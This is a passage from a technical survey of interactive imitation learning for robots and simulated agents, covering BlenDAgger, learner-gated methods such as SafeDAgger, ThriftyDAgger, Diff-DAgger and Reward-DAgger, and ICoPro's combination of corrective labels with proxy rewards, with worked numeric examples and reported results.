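The blended action moves the robot and becomes the training label. The system recalculates α at every step, separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. The policy gets a larger share when its action points the same way as the person's and the situation resembles its training data, while the person's share grows the further they push the control.

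Suppose the policy steers −0.1 with a confidence of 0.9 and the person steers −0.2. BlenDAgger's formula gives α ≈ 0.84, so the car steers about −0.12. If the person pushes to −0.6, α falls to about 0.03 and they have almost full control. They also get almost full control if they steer left while the policy steers right. This matters because averaging two good actions can produce a bad one. Wang and Kantor give the example of a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side but hits it if it averages left and right.

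Two of the researchers collected data with BlenDAgger and with HG-DAgger over five rounds. The final BlenDAgger policies scooped almonds into a bag in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for HG-DAgger, and put a can in a cupboard in 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent. These figures are rough because each policy had only 20 attempts, but BlenDAgger was ahead after every round on both tasks. In simulation, its success rate was 27 per cent on a coffee-making task, compared with 19 per cent for HG-DAgger, and 12 per cent on a microwave task, compared with 5 per cent. On a simpler pick-and-place task, both methods levelled off at about 90 per cent.

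The exact formula for α seems to matter less than the blending. On the coffee task, a constant α of 0.5 gave 15 per cent success after three rounds, compared with 27 per cent for the full method and 5 per cent for HG-DAgger. But with a constant α, the person needed 1.15 seconds to get the robot moving as they wanted, compared with 0.2 seconds for the full method. Another version moved the robot with blended actions but trained only on the person's input, and it reached 23 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the states the robot passes through during a shared correction, rather than from the blended labels. BlenDAgger's corrections also stayed closer to the training data, and control passed more smoothly between person and robot.

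Smith and colleagues also recruited 14 people with little or no experience of controlling robot arms. Each worked on one of the two real tasks with two policies, making five attempts per policy with each of the two methods. With BlenDAgger, they finished successful attempts faster and spent fewer steps intervening. There was no clear difference in their reported workload, and there was evidence that they found the two methods equally smooth.

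The novices' data were less useful than the researchers'. BlenDAgger produced better policies than HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons, but the improvements were smaller than with expert data. On the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger takeovers reduced the success rate to zero for both starting policies.

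## When the learner asks: SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and later gates

In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to correct the learner, so they have to watch the whole time. A learner-gated method instead computes a score at every state and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to let the learner act or request help. While the person has control, the system keeps checking a similar condition to decide when to return control to the learner. Gates differ mainly in what the score measures, which may be expected disagreement with the teacher, how unfamiliar the state is, the chance of failure or a lack of progress.

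### SafeDAgger: predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will be close to the teacher's. A state counts as safe if

‖learner's action − teacher's action‖² ≤ τ

SafeDAgger sets τ = 0.0025 for steering between −1 and +1, so a difference of more than 0.05 is unsafe. In the running example, the difference is 0.6 and its square is 0.36, far above τ. This calculation needs the teacher's action, so it is possible only in states the teacher has labelled. The second network learns from those states and then classifies new ones without consulting the teacher.

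During training, the learner drives wherever the network predicts "safe" and the teacher drives everywhere else. The algorithm adds only the "unsafe" states to the dataset, labeled with the teacher's actions, and then retrains both networks.

The test took place in a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the teacher. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 70,000 labelled states. The DAgger baseline trained on the same number, drawn at random from as many as 390,000 states per round. SafeDAgger's policy improved much faster, and after the third round it drove perfectly on three tracks it hadn't trained on. Since both learners had the same number of examples, the difference came from which states the examples covered.

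The gate was useful even before this training. With it switched on, the initial cloned policy completed all its laps, and the teacher drove only 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. A person couldn't take the wheel instantly as the program did, so Zhang and Cho also trained a gate that predicts disagreement one second ahead. This version showed a similar trend, but no human teacher took part.

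### EnsembleDAgger: doubt as well as disagreement

Like DAgger, SafeDAgger treats disagreements of the same size between learner and teacher as equally bad, whether the road is wide or runs beside a cliff. A learner can also agree with the teacher by chance in a state unlike any it has trained on.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of doubt. Like HG-DAgger's, it comes from an ensemble of networks and rises in unfamiliar states. If three networks steer −0.22, −0.20 and −0.18, the variance is about 0.0003. If they steer −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, it is about 0.11. The learner may act only if both of these conditions hold:

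‖average learner action − teacher's action‖² ≤ τ

variance of the learner's actions ≤ χ

The first condition uses the teacher's real action, so the full rule consults the teacher at every step. Menda and colleagues wanted to make training safer, not to save labels. But computing the variance doesn't require a teacher, and later gates use only the variance.

Their experiments, which used programs as teachers, suggest that variance is the better measure. In a pendulum-balancing task, they adjusted both rules so that each let the learner act in the same share of states. The variance rule let it act in states near the training data, while the disagreement rule let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where its action happened to match the teacher's. On a simulated running robot, the variance rule also produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

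Menda and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the learner's doubt can also miss danger. It treats familiar states as safe, but some tasks require the teacher to pass close to danger every time.

### LazyDAgger: one threshold to ask, another to hand back

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to request help and to return control, so control can switch rapidly between the person and the learner. LazyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues built on SafeDAgger, reduces this switching by using two thresholds. It requests help when the network predicts that the person's and the learner's actions differ by more than β_H, and returns control only when the actual difference falls below a smaller threshold, β_R. The system can measure the actual difference at that stage because the person is already supplying actions.

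Suppose the steering differences in seven successive states are 0.60, 0.35, 0.28, 0.32, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. Assume also that the predictions are perfect and that the differences don't depend on who is driving. With a single threshold of 0.3, the person acts in the first, second and fourth states, and control switches four times. With a second threshold of 0.1 for handing back, the person acts in all seven states, but control switches only twice.

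LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions before executing them, but stores the original actions as labels. The noise pushes the system into nearby states, so the labels cover a wider area around the problem.

On three simulated walking and running robots with a trained program as teacher, LazyDAgger switched control 79, 56 and 46 per cent less often than SafeDAgger. On the first robot, LazyDAgger took less of the teacher's time however quick each switch was. On the other two, it saved time only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions respectively.

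Hoque and colleagues also tested the two gates with a person helping a real robot to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Both gates used the same policy, which did not learn during the test. In ten attempts with each gate, SafeDAgger's led to 53 switches, 34 human actions and two successes, while LazyDAgger's led to 21 switches, 43 human actions and eight successes. SafeDAgger often ended the help before the robot was past the difficult part.

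### ThriftyDAgger: states that are familiar but risky

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed the blind spot in EnsembleDAgger by using two scores. Novelty is the variance across five networks, averaged over the dimensions of the action. Risk is an estimate of how likely the learner is to fail from here:

risk(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q* estimates the discounted probability that the learner will reach the goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. Its training target is 1 in a goal state. In any other state, the target is γ times the estimate for the next state and the action the learner would take there. With γ = 0.9999, an estimate of 0.4 for the next state gives a target of 0.39996 for the current state, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal.

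The system requests help if either score is too high:

novelty > δ_h or risk > β_h

It returns control only when both of these conditions hold:

‖learner's action − person's action‖² < δ_r and risk < β_r

Suppose the road in the running example crosses a narrow bridge, which appears in every demonstration lap. Five networks steer −0.02, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, so novelty is 0.00012. But the learner hits the railing in six attempts out of ten, so *Q* is about 0.4 and risk about 0.6. With invented thresholds of δ_h = 0.02 for novelty and β_h = 0.5 for risk, only risk exceeds its threshold, and the learner requests help.

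Halfway across, the person steers 0.03 and the learner would steer 0. The squared difference of 0.0009 is below a δ_r of 0.01, but the person keeps control if risk is still 0.3 and β_r is 0.1. The learner regains control after the bridge, once risk has dropped to, say, 0.05. A gate based on variance alone would have let the learner drive into the railing.

Choosing four thresholds by hand would be difficult, so the user sets α_h, the share of time steps at which the learner may request help. If α_h = 0.01 and the learner has visited 10,000 states, the system sets δ_h and β_h so that 100 of those states score above each threshold. It sets β_r to the median risk and δ_r to the average difference between the learner's and the person's actions in the states where the person acted. It recalculates the thresholds after every attempt at the task.

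Each score has its own allowance, so together they can trigger requests at twice the rate set by the budget, α_h. In one experiment with α_h = 0.01, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. The budget also doesn't limit how long the person stays in control after the learner asks.

In that experiment, a person taught a simulated arm to place a ring over a peg. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. The table shows how much work the person did during those steps and how many times the final policy succeeded without help.

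| Method | Requests or takeovers | Human actions | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but also had by far the most labels, so the table doesn't show that its labels were better. However, the number of labels can't fully explain the result. Without the novelty score, ThriftyDAgger collected 2,555 human actions, more than HG-DAgger, but succeeded only 49 times. It also succeeded 49 times without the risk score.

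ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger did not hold on every task. On a simulated block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger in 56. When a surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, but that difference is too small to be good evidence that ThriftyDAgger is better.

### Fleet-DAgger: a few people and many robots

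If several robots request help at once, the system also has to decide which of them gets it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem for *N* robots that share one policy and a much smaller number *M* of people. They measure success by return on human effort (ROHE), the expected value of

(*M* ÷ *N*) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The total reward covers all the robots, and human time is the number of time steps people spend helping them. Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots. If the fleet earns a reward of 5,000 with 999 steps of help, its ROHE is 0.1 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5. If it earns 6,000 with 1,999 steps of help, its ROHE falls to 0.3 even though the reward is higher.

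Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends each free person to the unassisted robot with the highest score. People stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. Any of the earlier gates can supply the score, so Fleet-DAgger is a family of algorithms.

The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend ranks robots in three groups. Robots that can't continue without a reset come first, because they collect no reward in the meantime. Robots with high uncertainty come next, and then those at risk of getting stuck. Suppose two people are looking after four cars, of which one is in a ditch, one is on an unfamiliar road, one is drifting towards a ditch and one is driving normally. One person resets the car in the ditch and the other takes over the car on the unfamiliar road,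 so the drifting car has to wait.

The order is different at the start of training, when the policy is poor and robots keep getting stuck. People then leave the stuck robots alone and drive others instead, because resetting a robot produces no training data.

With 100 simulated robots, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the ROHE of the alternatives. That figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and ROHE rises when a fleet needs less help as well as when it performs better, so the robots didn't necessarily do 8.8 times as much work. Hoque and colleagues also tried the approach on four real robot arms that pushed blocks, with two people helping over the internet.

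### Diff-DAgger: when there are two right answers

Variance between networks is misleading when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose a car can pass a pothole on either side. If half the networks steer −0.5 and half steer +0.5, the variance is 0.25, even though the situation is familiar and every network's action is good. EnsembleDAgger assumes that the teacher usually handles a given situation the same way.

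Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use a single diffusion policy instead. Such a policy trains by adding random noise to the teacher's actions and learning to predict the noise. Its loss is

‖actual noise − predicted noise‖²

While the policy is driving, Diff-DAgger adds noise to each action the policy chooses and computes the same loss, averaged over many noise samples. Passing the pothole on the left and passing it on the right both resemble training examples, so either gives a low loss. An action in an unfamiliar state usually gives a high one. The system requests help when the loss stays above a chosen quantile of the training losses for *K* steps in a row, so a brief spike doesn't interrupt the expert. After a request, the expert finishes the task.

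Lee and colleagues tested how well Diff-DAgger's gate predicted failure in three simulated tasks with camera images. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a gate catches most failures and raises few false alarms. Diff-DAgger's F1 score was 42.7 per cent higher than EnsembleDAgger's and 22.6 per cent higher than ThriftyDAgger's. With equal numbers of expert demonstrations, its policies also completed tasks 20.6 per cent more often on average. The experts were programs in the simulated tasks and a person in two tasks on a real robot.

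Lee and colleagues also report cutting the time taken by a factor of 7.8. The saving is mostly in computing time, because the method trains and runs one network instead of five. The human teacher's work did not necessarily fall by the same factor.

### Force mismatch: detecting trouble by touch

Cameras may not show that a plug is slightly out of line with its socket, but the contact force will. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, train a policy to predict the forces it will encounter as well as its movements. Fifty times a second, the system compares the prediction with the force at the end of the arm:

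mismatch = |predicted force − measured force|, summed over three forces and three torques

If the policy predicts 5 newtons in the direction of insertion and no other force, but the sensors measure 14 newtons in that direction and 3 sideways, the mismatch is 9 + 3 = 12. The threshold for inserting a USB plug in simulation was 11, so the robot would stop and wait for a person to guide it.

On five insertion tasks, an average of 98.8 per cent of the alarms were correct. For alarms based on the policy's internal uncertainty, its reconstruction error or its position error, the averages were between 73 and 76 per cent. Huang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each task so that every method caught all the failures. A threshold chosen in advance for a new task might miss some. The gate also can't detect that an arm is heading for the wrong socket until the arm touches something.

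After 50 corrections per task, the full system succeeded in 77.2 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 31.6 per cent for HG-DAgger. Much of this difference may come from how the system learns from corrections, which is similar to the residual policy in Compliant Residual DAgger. Huang and colleagues didn't test the gate's contribution separately or measure human time.

### Reward-DAgger: watching for progress

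In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (October 2026) proposed a gate that uses only the policy's results. They argue that earlier gates, such as ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and the adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) of Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), commonly need retraining or recalibration when the task or the policy changes.

Reward-DAgger uses a large pretrained model to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, given the video so far and a written instruction. The gate applies two tests to the recent estimates, both based on a rank correlation between progress and time. This correlation is +1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and about 0 if there is no trend.

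- **Sudden loss:** over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05 from its highest point. This might happen when the robot drops an object.
- **No progress:** over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0. This might happen when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

Either test triggers a takeover, and the expert finishes the attempt. Li and colleagues used the same settings for four simulated and four real tasks, with two kinds of policy. They had tuned these settings jointly on four simulated tasks, after finding that settings tuned on one task didn't transfer reliably to others.

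For the real tasks, a person corrected the robot over two rounds of training. The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts in which the robot succeeded without help.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
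| Take two objects out of a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Reward-DAgger did best on two tasks, tied with Diff-DAgger on the marker task and came second to ThriftyDAgger on the bread task. A single attempt changes the success rate by 5 percentage points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. In simulation, with a trained policy as the expert, Reward-DAgger had the highest final success rate on two of four tasks.

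The results for return on human effort were also mixed. After the second round, Reward-DAgger scored highest on three of the four real tasks, but Diff-DAgger was marginally ahead on the basket task, at 0.773 to 0.769. Diff-DAgger had also led on block stacking after the first round. These values aren't comparable with Fleet-DAgger's, because Li and colleagues use a different formula:

ROHE = success rate with help available ÷ (1 + share of attempts in which the expert intervenes)

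By this formula, a robot that never asks and succeeds half the time scores 0.5, the same as a robot that asks every time and always succeeds. The length of the help doesn't affect the score. On the real robot, the success rate was partly an estimate. If the gate triggered, a person judged whether an expert could still have rescued the attempt, and a "yes" counted as a success.

The gate reacts to results, so it can trigger late. On one simulated task, it could reach a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful attempts) of 80 per cent by triggering 18 per cent of the way through the allowed time. To reach 95 per cent accuracy, it had to wait until 39 per cent of the time had passed. Li and colleagues accept that this delay makes the gate unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

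### Where gates fail

The most serious failure is a confident error, where the learner is wrong and the score is low. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and then their variance is small. LazyDAgger failed twice in the fabric experiment, both times because the gate didn't request help when the robot's action was far from the right one.

Such errors can also persist. SafeDAgger adds only the states its second network classifies as unsafe, so when that network classifies a dangerous state as safe, neither it nor the policy receives the labeled example that would correct it. A person watching the robot might have noticed the mistake. ThriftyDAgger's risk score offers some protection because it also learns from whether the robot's own attempts succeed.

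Thresholds can also become outdated. A variance of 0.02 may be normal for an early policy but a sign of trouble for a later one, so a fixed threshold would trigger too many requests at first and too few later. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger recalculate their thresholds during training, but a threshold based on a quantile can trigger too many requests late in training. If it always marks the riskiest 1 per cent of visited states, some states will exceed it even when the policy no longer needs help. Reward-DAgger avoids recalibration because progress means the same thing for every policy, but it depends on an accurate model of progress on the task.

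Finally, a gate fills the dataset with hard states. Zhang and Cho consider this an advantage, and their racing results support this view. But the dataset no longer reflects how often each situation occurs, and a learner that trains mostly on emergencies may handle ordinary stretches badly, like the car that Spencer and colleagues trained with HG-DAgger, which weaved. SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger both keep the original demonstrations in the dataset, which should limit the effect, but their experiments didn't measure the effect separately.

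### Fewer requests or less supervision

A method that makes fewer requests can still require more work. In the ring-and-peg experiment, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 32 per cent less often than the person chose to intervene with HG-DAgger, but it required 2.4 times as many human actions. If time spent watching is not counted, ThriftyDAgger would save time only if each interruption took longer than about 61 actions.

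But HG-DAgger also requires the person to watch the robot during the other 8,295 steps. If watching counts as much as acting, HG-DAgger occupies the person for all 10,000 steps, and ThriftyDAgger occupies them for 4,153 steps plus the time taken by 84 interruptions. ThriftyDAgger then saves up to 58 per cent of the person's time, and still saves some as long as each interruption takes less time than about 70 actions. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the person has something else to do while the robot works.

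Hoque and colleagues measured this directly in the ThriftyDAgger study. Ten people each looked after three simulated robots. With the learner-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and had no time for the game.

| Average per person | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 7.9 | 25% |
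| Time spent controlling robots | 533 seconds | 365 seconds | 31% |
| Time controlling or watching | 793 seconds | 365 seconds | 54% |

The last figure is somewhat too high, because displaying three robots at once slowed the HG-DAgger sessions. If those sessions had been as short as ThriftyDAgger's, the saving would have been about 42 per cent. The robots also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.1 for HG-DAgger.

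This required a good gate. With SafeDAgger, people had to intervene 22.1 times, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks, and people found 17.7 pairs of cards, compared with 33.0 pairs with ThriftyDAgger. People also found SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger more frustrating than the other two methods.

In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce how much a person has to control the robot. A program built from one human demonstration supplies most of the later demonstrations and corrections. They report 9 to 10 times less human operation than with standard methods, at comparable performance. But the person still has to watch the robot throughout, in case both the learner and the program are about to fail.

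## Combining corrective labels with an imperfect reward: ICoPro

DAgger and most methods based on it only imitate the teacher, so they copy the teacher's mistakes and need labels for every kind of situation in which the learner goes wrong. A reward could guide the learner where it has no labels and help it recover from incorrect ones.

But designers usually have only a proxy reward, which describes the wanted behaviour roughly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of rewarding cars for their average speed to improve traffic flow. The cars might learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast. Other proxy rewards are accurate but rare. A penalty for crashing gives a learner very little information about how to drive.

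In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) combine both signals in an algorithm called ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards), which they first released in 2024. They expect the teacher and the reward to be wrong in different situations, so each can compensate for the other's errors. They have no theory yet of when this holds, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

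### DQfD and the margin loss

ICoPro's central loss function comes from work on demonstrations. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), trained a network on recorded human play and then let it continue with reinforcement learning. In deep Q-learning, the network predicts a Q-value for every action, and the learner normally takes the action with the highest one. The training target for an action is

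target = reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next state

Demonstrations cause a problem here because they contain only the actions the human took. The network's values for all other actions are guesses. The formula picks out the highest value, which may be a bad guess, and passes it back to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds a margin loss, which pushes the other actions below the human's:

loss = max over all actions *a* of [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + margin] − *Q*(*s*, teacher's action)

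The margin is zero for the teacher's action and a fixed positive number for every other action. If the car in the running example can steer left, steer right or drive straight on, and the teacher's label is "left", the margin is zero for steering left and 0.8, as in DQfD, for the other two actions.

| | Right | Left (label) | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Q-value plus margin | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

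The loss is 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2. Training lowers the value of steering right and raises that of steering left, until left is at least 0.8 above both alternatives and the loss is zero. The margin loss depends only on the gaps between the action values, so adding 10 to all three would leave it unchanged. The learner therefore still needs the reward to estimate each action's value.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve human demonstrations per game. On 41 games, it did better over the first million steps than a similar algorithm without demonstrations. It eventually beat the best demonstration on 14 games, while pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator on every game. A reward can therefore help a learner outperform its teacher. But DQfD learned from the games' real scores, and the human recorded all the demonstrations before training began. *Active Deep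 Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) let the learner request demonstrations during training. ICoPro instead requests corrections of single actions and doesn't assume that the reward is right.

### The three phases of ICoPro

ICoPro repeats three phases, between 100 and 400 times in the experiments:

1. The learner acts for a while, usually for 5,000 steps in Atari games. The algorithm picks short segments of this behaviour at random and shows them to the teacher, who can correct one action in each segment or pass if they are all good.
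2. The network trains on all the labels collected so far, using the margin loss, until its preferred action matches more than 98 per cent of them.
3. The network trains on the learner's experience by reinforcement learning, with the proxy reward. The margin loss stays in force.

The third phase spreads the effect of a label to the states that lead up to the labelled one. Suppose the second phase raised the highest Q-value on the bend from 2.0 to 2.3. With γ = 0.99 and no reward along the way, the target for the action that brought the car there rises from 1.98 to about 2.28. A second reinforcement learning loss does the same over several steps, usually 20, so the effect reaches earlier states faster. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss lacks a firm theoretical basis here, but they find it useful.

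The margin loss must continue in this phase because the learner never carried out the teacher's actions. Its experience shows what happened after it steered right on the bend, but not what would have happened if it had steered left. Reinforcement learning alone could therefore undo what the learner learned from the label. A takeover avoids this problem because the corrected action is carried out and the data include its consequences.

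The teacher labels at most 1 per cent of the learner's steps. For the rest, ICoPro makes up pseudo-labels, using the target network. This is an older copy of the network that supplies the "highest Q-value in the next state" and changes only occasionally. In each state without a real label, ICoPro treats the target network's preferred action as if the teacher had chosen it. The full loss is

loss = one-step loss + multi-step loss + ½ × margin loss on real labels + ½ × margin loss on pseudo-labels

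At the start of the third phase, the target network is a copy of the network that was just trained on the teacher's labels, so its pseudo-labels can extend what was learned from them to similar states. The pseudo-labels also keep the policy from changing too abruptly. But they contain no new information from the teacher. If the target network is wrong about a state, its pseudo-label reinforces the error until the reward or a later correction outweighs it.

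ICoPro uses a margin of only 0.05, which would reduce the loss in the example from 1.2 to 0.45. A smaller margin still ranks the teacher's action highest, but changes the values learned from the reward less.

### Results with simulated teachers

Most of the experiments used a simulated teacher that Jiang and colleagues had trained with Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning. For each state in a segment, the teacher used its own Q-function to compare the value of its preferred action with that of the learner's, and it corrected the learner's action where the gap was largest. A person can't look up these gaps and may notice a crash without recognising the decision that caused it, so a label from the simulated teacher is probably more useful than one from a typical person.

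In the driving test, the learner shared a five-lane road with 40 other cars. Once a second, it could speed up, slow down, change lane in either direction or do nothing. It received 1,500 labels over 150,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues tried five proxy rewards, the sparsest of which gave −1 for a crash and nothing otherwise. ICoPro drove nearly as well as the teacher with all five, whereas Rainbow, trained on the reward alone, was unstable and often ended up driving worse. The teacher had trained on only one of the five rewards, so with the other four its labels contained information that the learner's reward lacked.

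A version of DQfD that used the same labels avoided crashes and covered distance about as well as ICoPro. On this task, the benefit came from combining labels with a reward, and ICoPro's own additions made little difference.

The Atari games were harder, with up to 18 actions. The table shows the scores with the smaller of two label budgets. Learners had 500,000 steps in Boxing and 2 million in the other games.

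| Game | Labels | Reward alone | Adapted HG-DAgger | Adapted DQfD | ICoPro | Simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 500 | 2.0 | 17.9 | 39.3 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 707 | 508 | 1,003 | 1,167 | 1,072 |
| Battlezone | 2,000 | 17,058 | 14,682 | 17,004 | 19,969 | 24,485 |
| Frostbite | 2,000 | 2,766 | 1,561 | 3,146 | 3,368 | 5,648 |
| Alien | 2,000 | 1,320 | 1,583 | 1,076 | 1,737 | 2,909 |
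| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,000 | 1,774 | 2,342 | 1,953 | 2,559 | 3,540 |
| Hero | 8,000 | 19,414 | 10,618 | 16,525 | 17,863 | 26,866 |

In Boxing, ICoPro nearly matched its teacher with labels on only 0.1 per cent of its steps. The results varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 23.9. Increasing the number of labels to 2,000 left the average almost unchanged, at 61.5, but reduced the standard deviation to 2.5.

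In Hero, ICoPro did worse than training on the reward alone. Doubling the labels to 16,000 raised its score to 23,344, still below the teacher's. With the small label budget, ICoPro also scored far below the teacher in Frostbite and Alien. In Alien, behaviour cloning on the labels ICoPro had collected scored 1,711, almost the same as ICoPro itself. The two also scored about the same with the larger budget, so the reward added very little beyond the labels.

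The Atari experiments don't test whether labels can correct a faulty reward, because the teacher had trained on the same proxy reward as the learner, only for longer. In Boxing, Rainbow scored 2.0 after 500,000 steps, and the teacher, also a Rainbow agent, scored 66.1 after 10 million. In this game, the 500 labels mainly saved the learner millions of steps of trial and error.

Jiang and colleagues adapted HG-DAgger by removing the third phase from ICoPro, so nobody takes control and the learner receives isolated labels instead of complete recoveries. The comparison therefore shows how much the reward helps when labels are sparse, but not how ICoPro would compare with a method in which a person takes control. Adaptations of PVP, a method that learns values from takeovers, scored below ICoPro in every game in the table.

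Jiang and colleagues also compared ICoPro with published results for ActionImitation, a method by Ilhan, Gow and Perez Liebana that learns from advice about actions. To match the performance of equally skilled teachers, ICoPro needed 375 labels in Pong, 2,000 in Freeway and 8,000 in Enduro, while ActionImitation used 10,000 in each game.

### What the pseudo-labels and fine-tuning contribute

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro without the pseudo-labels and, separately, without the second phase, fine-tuning. The adapted DQfD has neither, so it serves as the case with both removed. These scores are again for the small label budget.

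| Version | Boxing | Battlezone | Alien | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICoPro | 61.4 | 19,969 | 1,737 | 17,863 |
| Without pseudo-labels | 40.6 | 16,465 | 1,269 | 15,420 |
| Without fine-tuning | 19.4 | 21,253 | 892 | 9,759 |
| Without either | 39.3 | 17,004 | 1,076 | 16,525 |

Using pseudo-labels without fine-tuning did worse than using neither in Boxing, Alien and Hero, and slightly worse in two of the other games. This is probably because the target network hasn't yet learned the teacher's labels, so the pseudo-labels mostly repeat its own mistakes. In Battlezone, however, the version without fine-tuning beat full ICoPro. Each version with one part removed had only three training runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

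### When the labels are wrong

To imitate a careless teacher, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the simulated teacher's labels with random actions. ICoPro's performance held up well when fewer than a quarter of the labels were random. When half were random, the learner still did significantly better than a policy as erratic as its teacher. But the simulated teacher always knew which states to correct, and choosing them is part of a teacher's skill.

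A harder test used weaker teachers, which chose both the states and the actions badly. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, the worst teacher scored about −15, yet its learner scored above +10. Weaker teachers still tended to produce weaker learners, and more labels from a bad teacher sometimes made the result worse. Extra labels with random errors did not necessarily make it worse. Random errors partly cancel out, while a weak teacher is likely to repeat the same mistake.

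A reward doesn't always offset the effect of bad advice. In a simple game environment, *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the rule "go up whenever you are on a ladder" made learning much worse, and that imperfect advice could harm performance even when combined with extra rewards designed to guide the learner. A general rule like this applies whenever the learner is on a ladder, so it can do more damage than one mistaken label.

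### Labels from people

People also trained ICoPro on highway driving, Pong and Seaquest, with fewer than 500 labels for each task. They watched a video of each segment and then chose which action to correct, so they didn't have to react in real time or be able to play the game. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

The Seaquest results are the clearest evidence that labels can add what a reward omits. The player steers a submarine, and the proxy reward gave a point for shooting a fish but nothing for rescuing a diver. After about 100,000 steps, the human-taught learner rescued 3.2 divers per game on average. The simulated teacher, which had trained on the proxy reward for 4.6 million steps, rescued 1.9. Behaviour cloning on the same human labels rescued 2.1, so the proxy reward also helped the learner, even though it gave no points for rescues.

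On the highway, the instructions were to drive as fast as possible, overtake and avoid crashes, and the only reward was −1 for a crash. The human-taught learner averaged 29 metres per second, close to the maximum of 30, and crashed in 22 per cent of its attempts. Behaviour cloning was slower and crashed in 41 per cent. Rainbow never learned to overtake at such speed from this reward alone. The human-taught learner was faster but less safe than the simulated teacher from the earlier tests, which drove at 24 metres per second and crashed in 10 per cent of attempts.

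In Pong, the human-taught learner scored 7.8 on average and behaviour cloning scored −11.3. The learner also hit the ball with more of the paddle, as a person would, while the simulated teacher tended to use the corner.

These results show that real labels can work, but we can't judge how much the results depend on a particular person without knowing how many teachers there were. The label counts also leave out the time spent choosing what to correct. An Atari segment of 25 steps lasts about 1.7 seconds, so just watching 500 of them takes about 14 minutes. Some of that time is spent on segments with nothing to correct, because ICoPro picks segments at random. In the first version of the paper, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) suggested that choosing segments better could further reduce the number of labels.

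### Other ways to balance or stretch the signals

ICoPro gives the labels and the reward fixed weights in every state, although a teacher may be reliable in some states and not in others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed this when people guided a robot arm to hang a decorative knot on a hook. The operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely when they tried to get it onto the hook. Their method, SiLRI, learns a separate weight λ for each state:

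loss = [−*Q*(*s*, policy's action) + λ(*s*) × ‖policy's action − person's average action‖²] ÷ (1 + λ(*s*))

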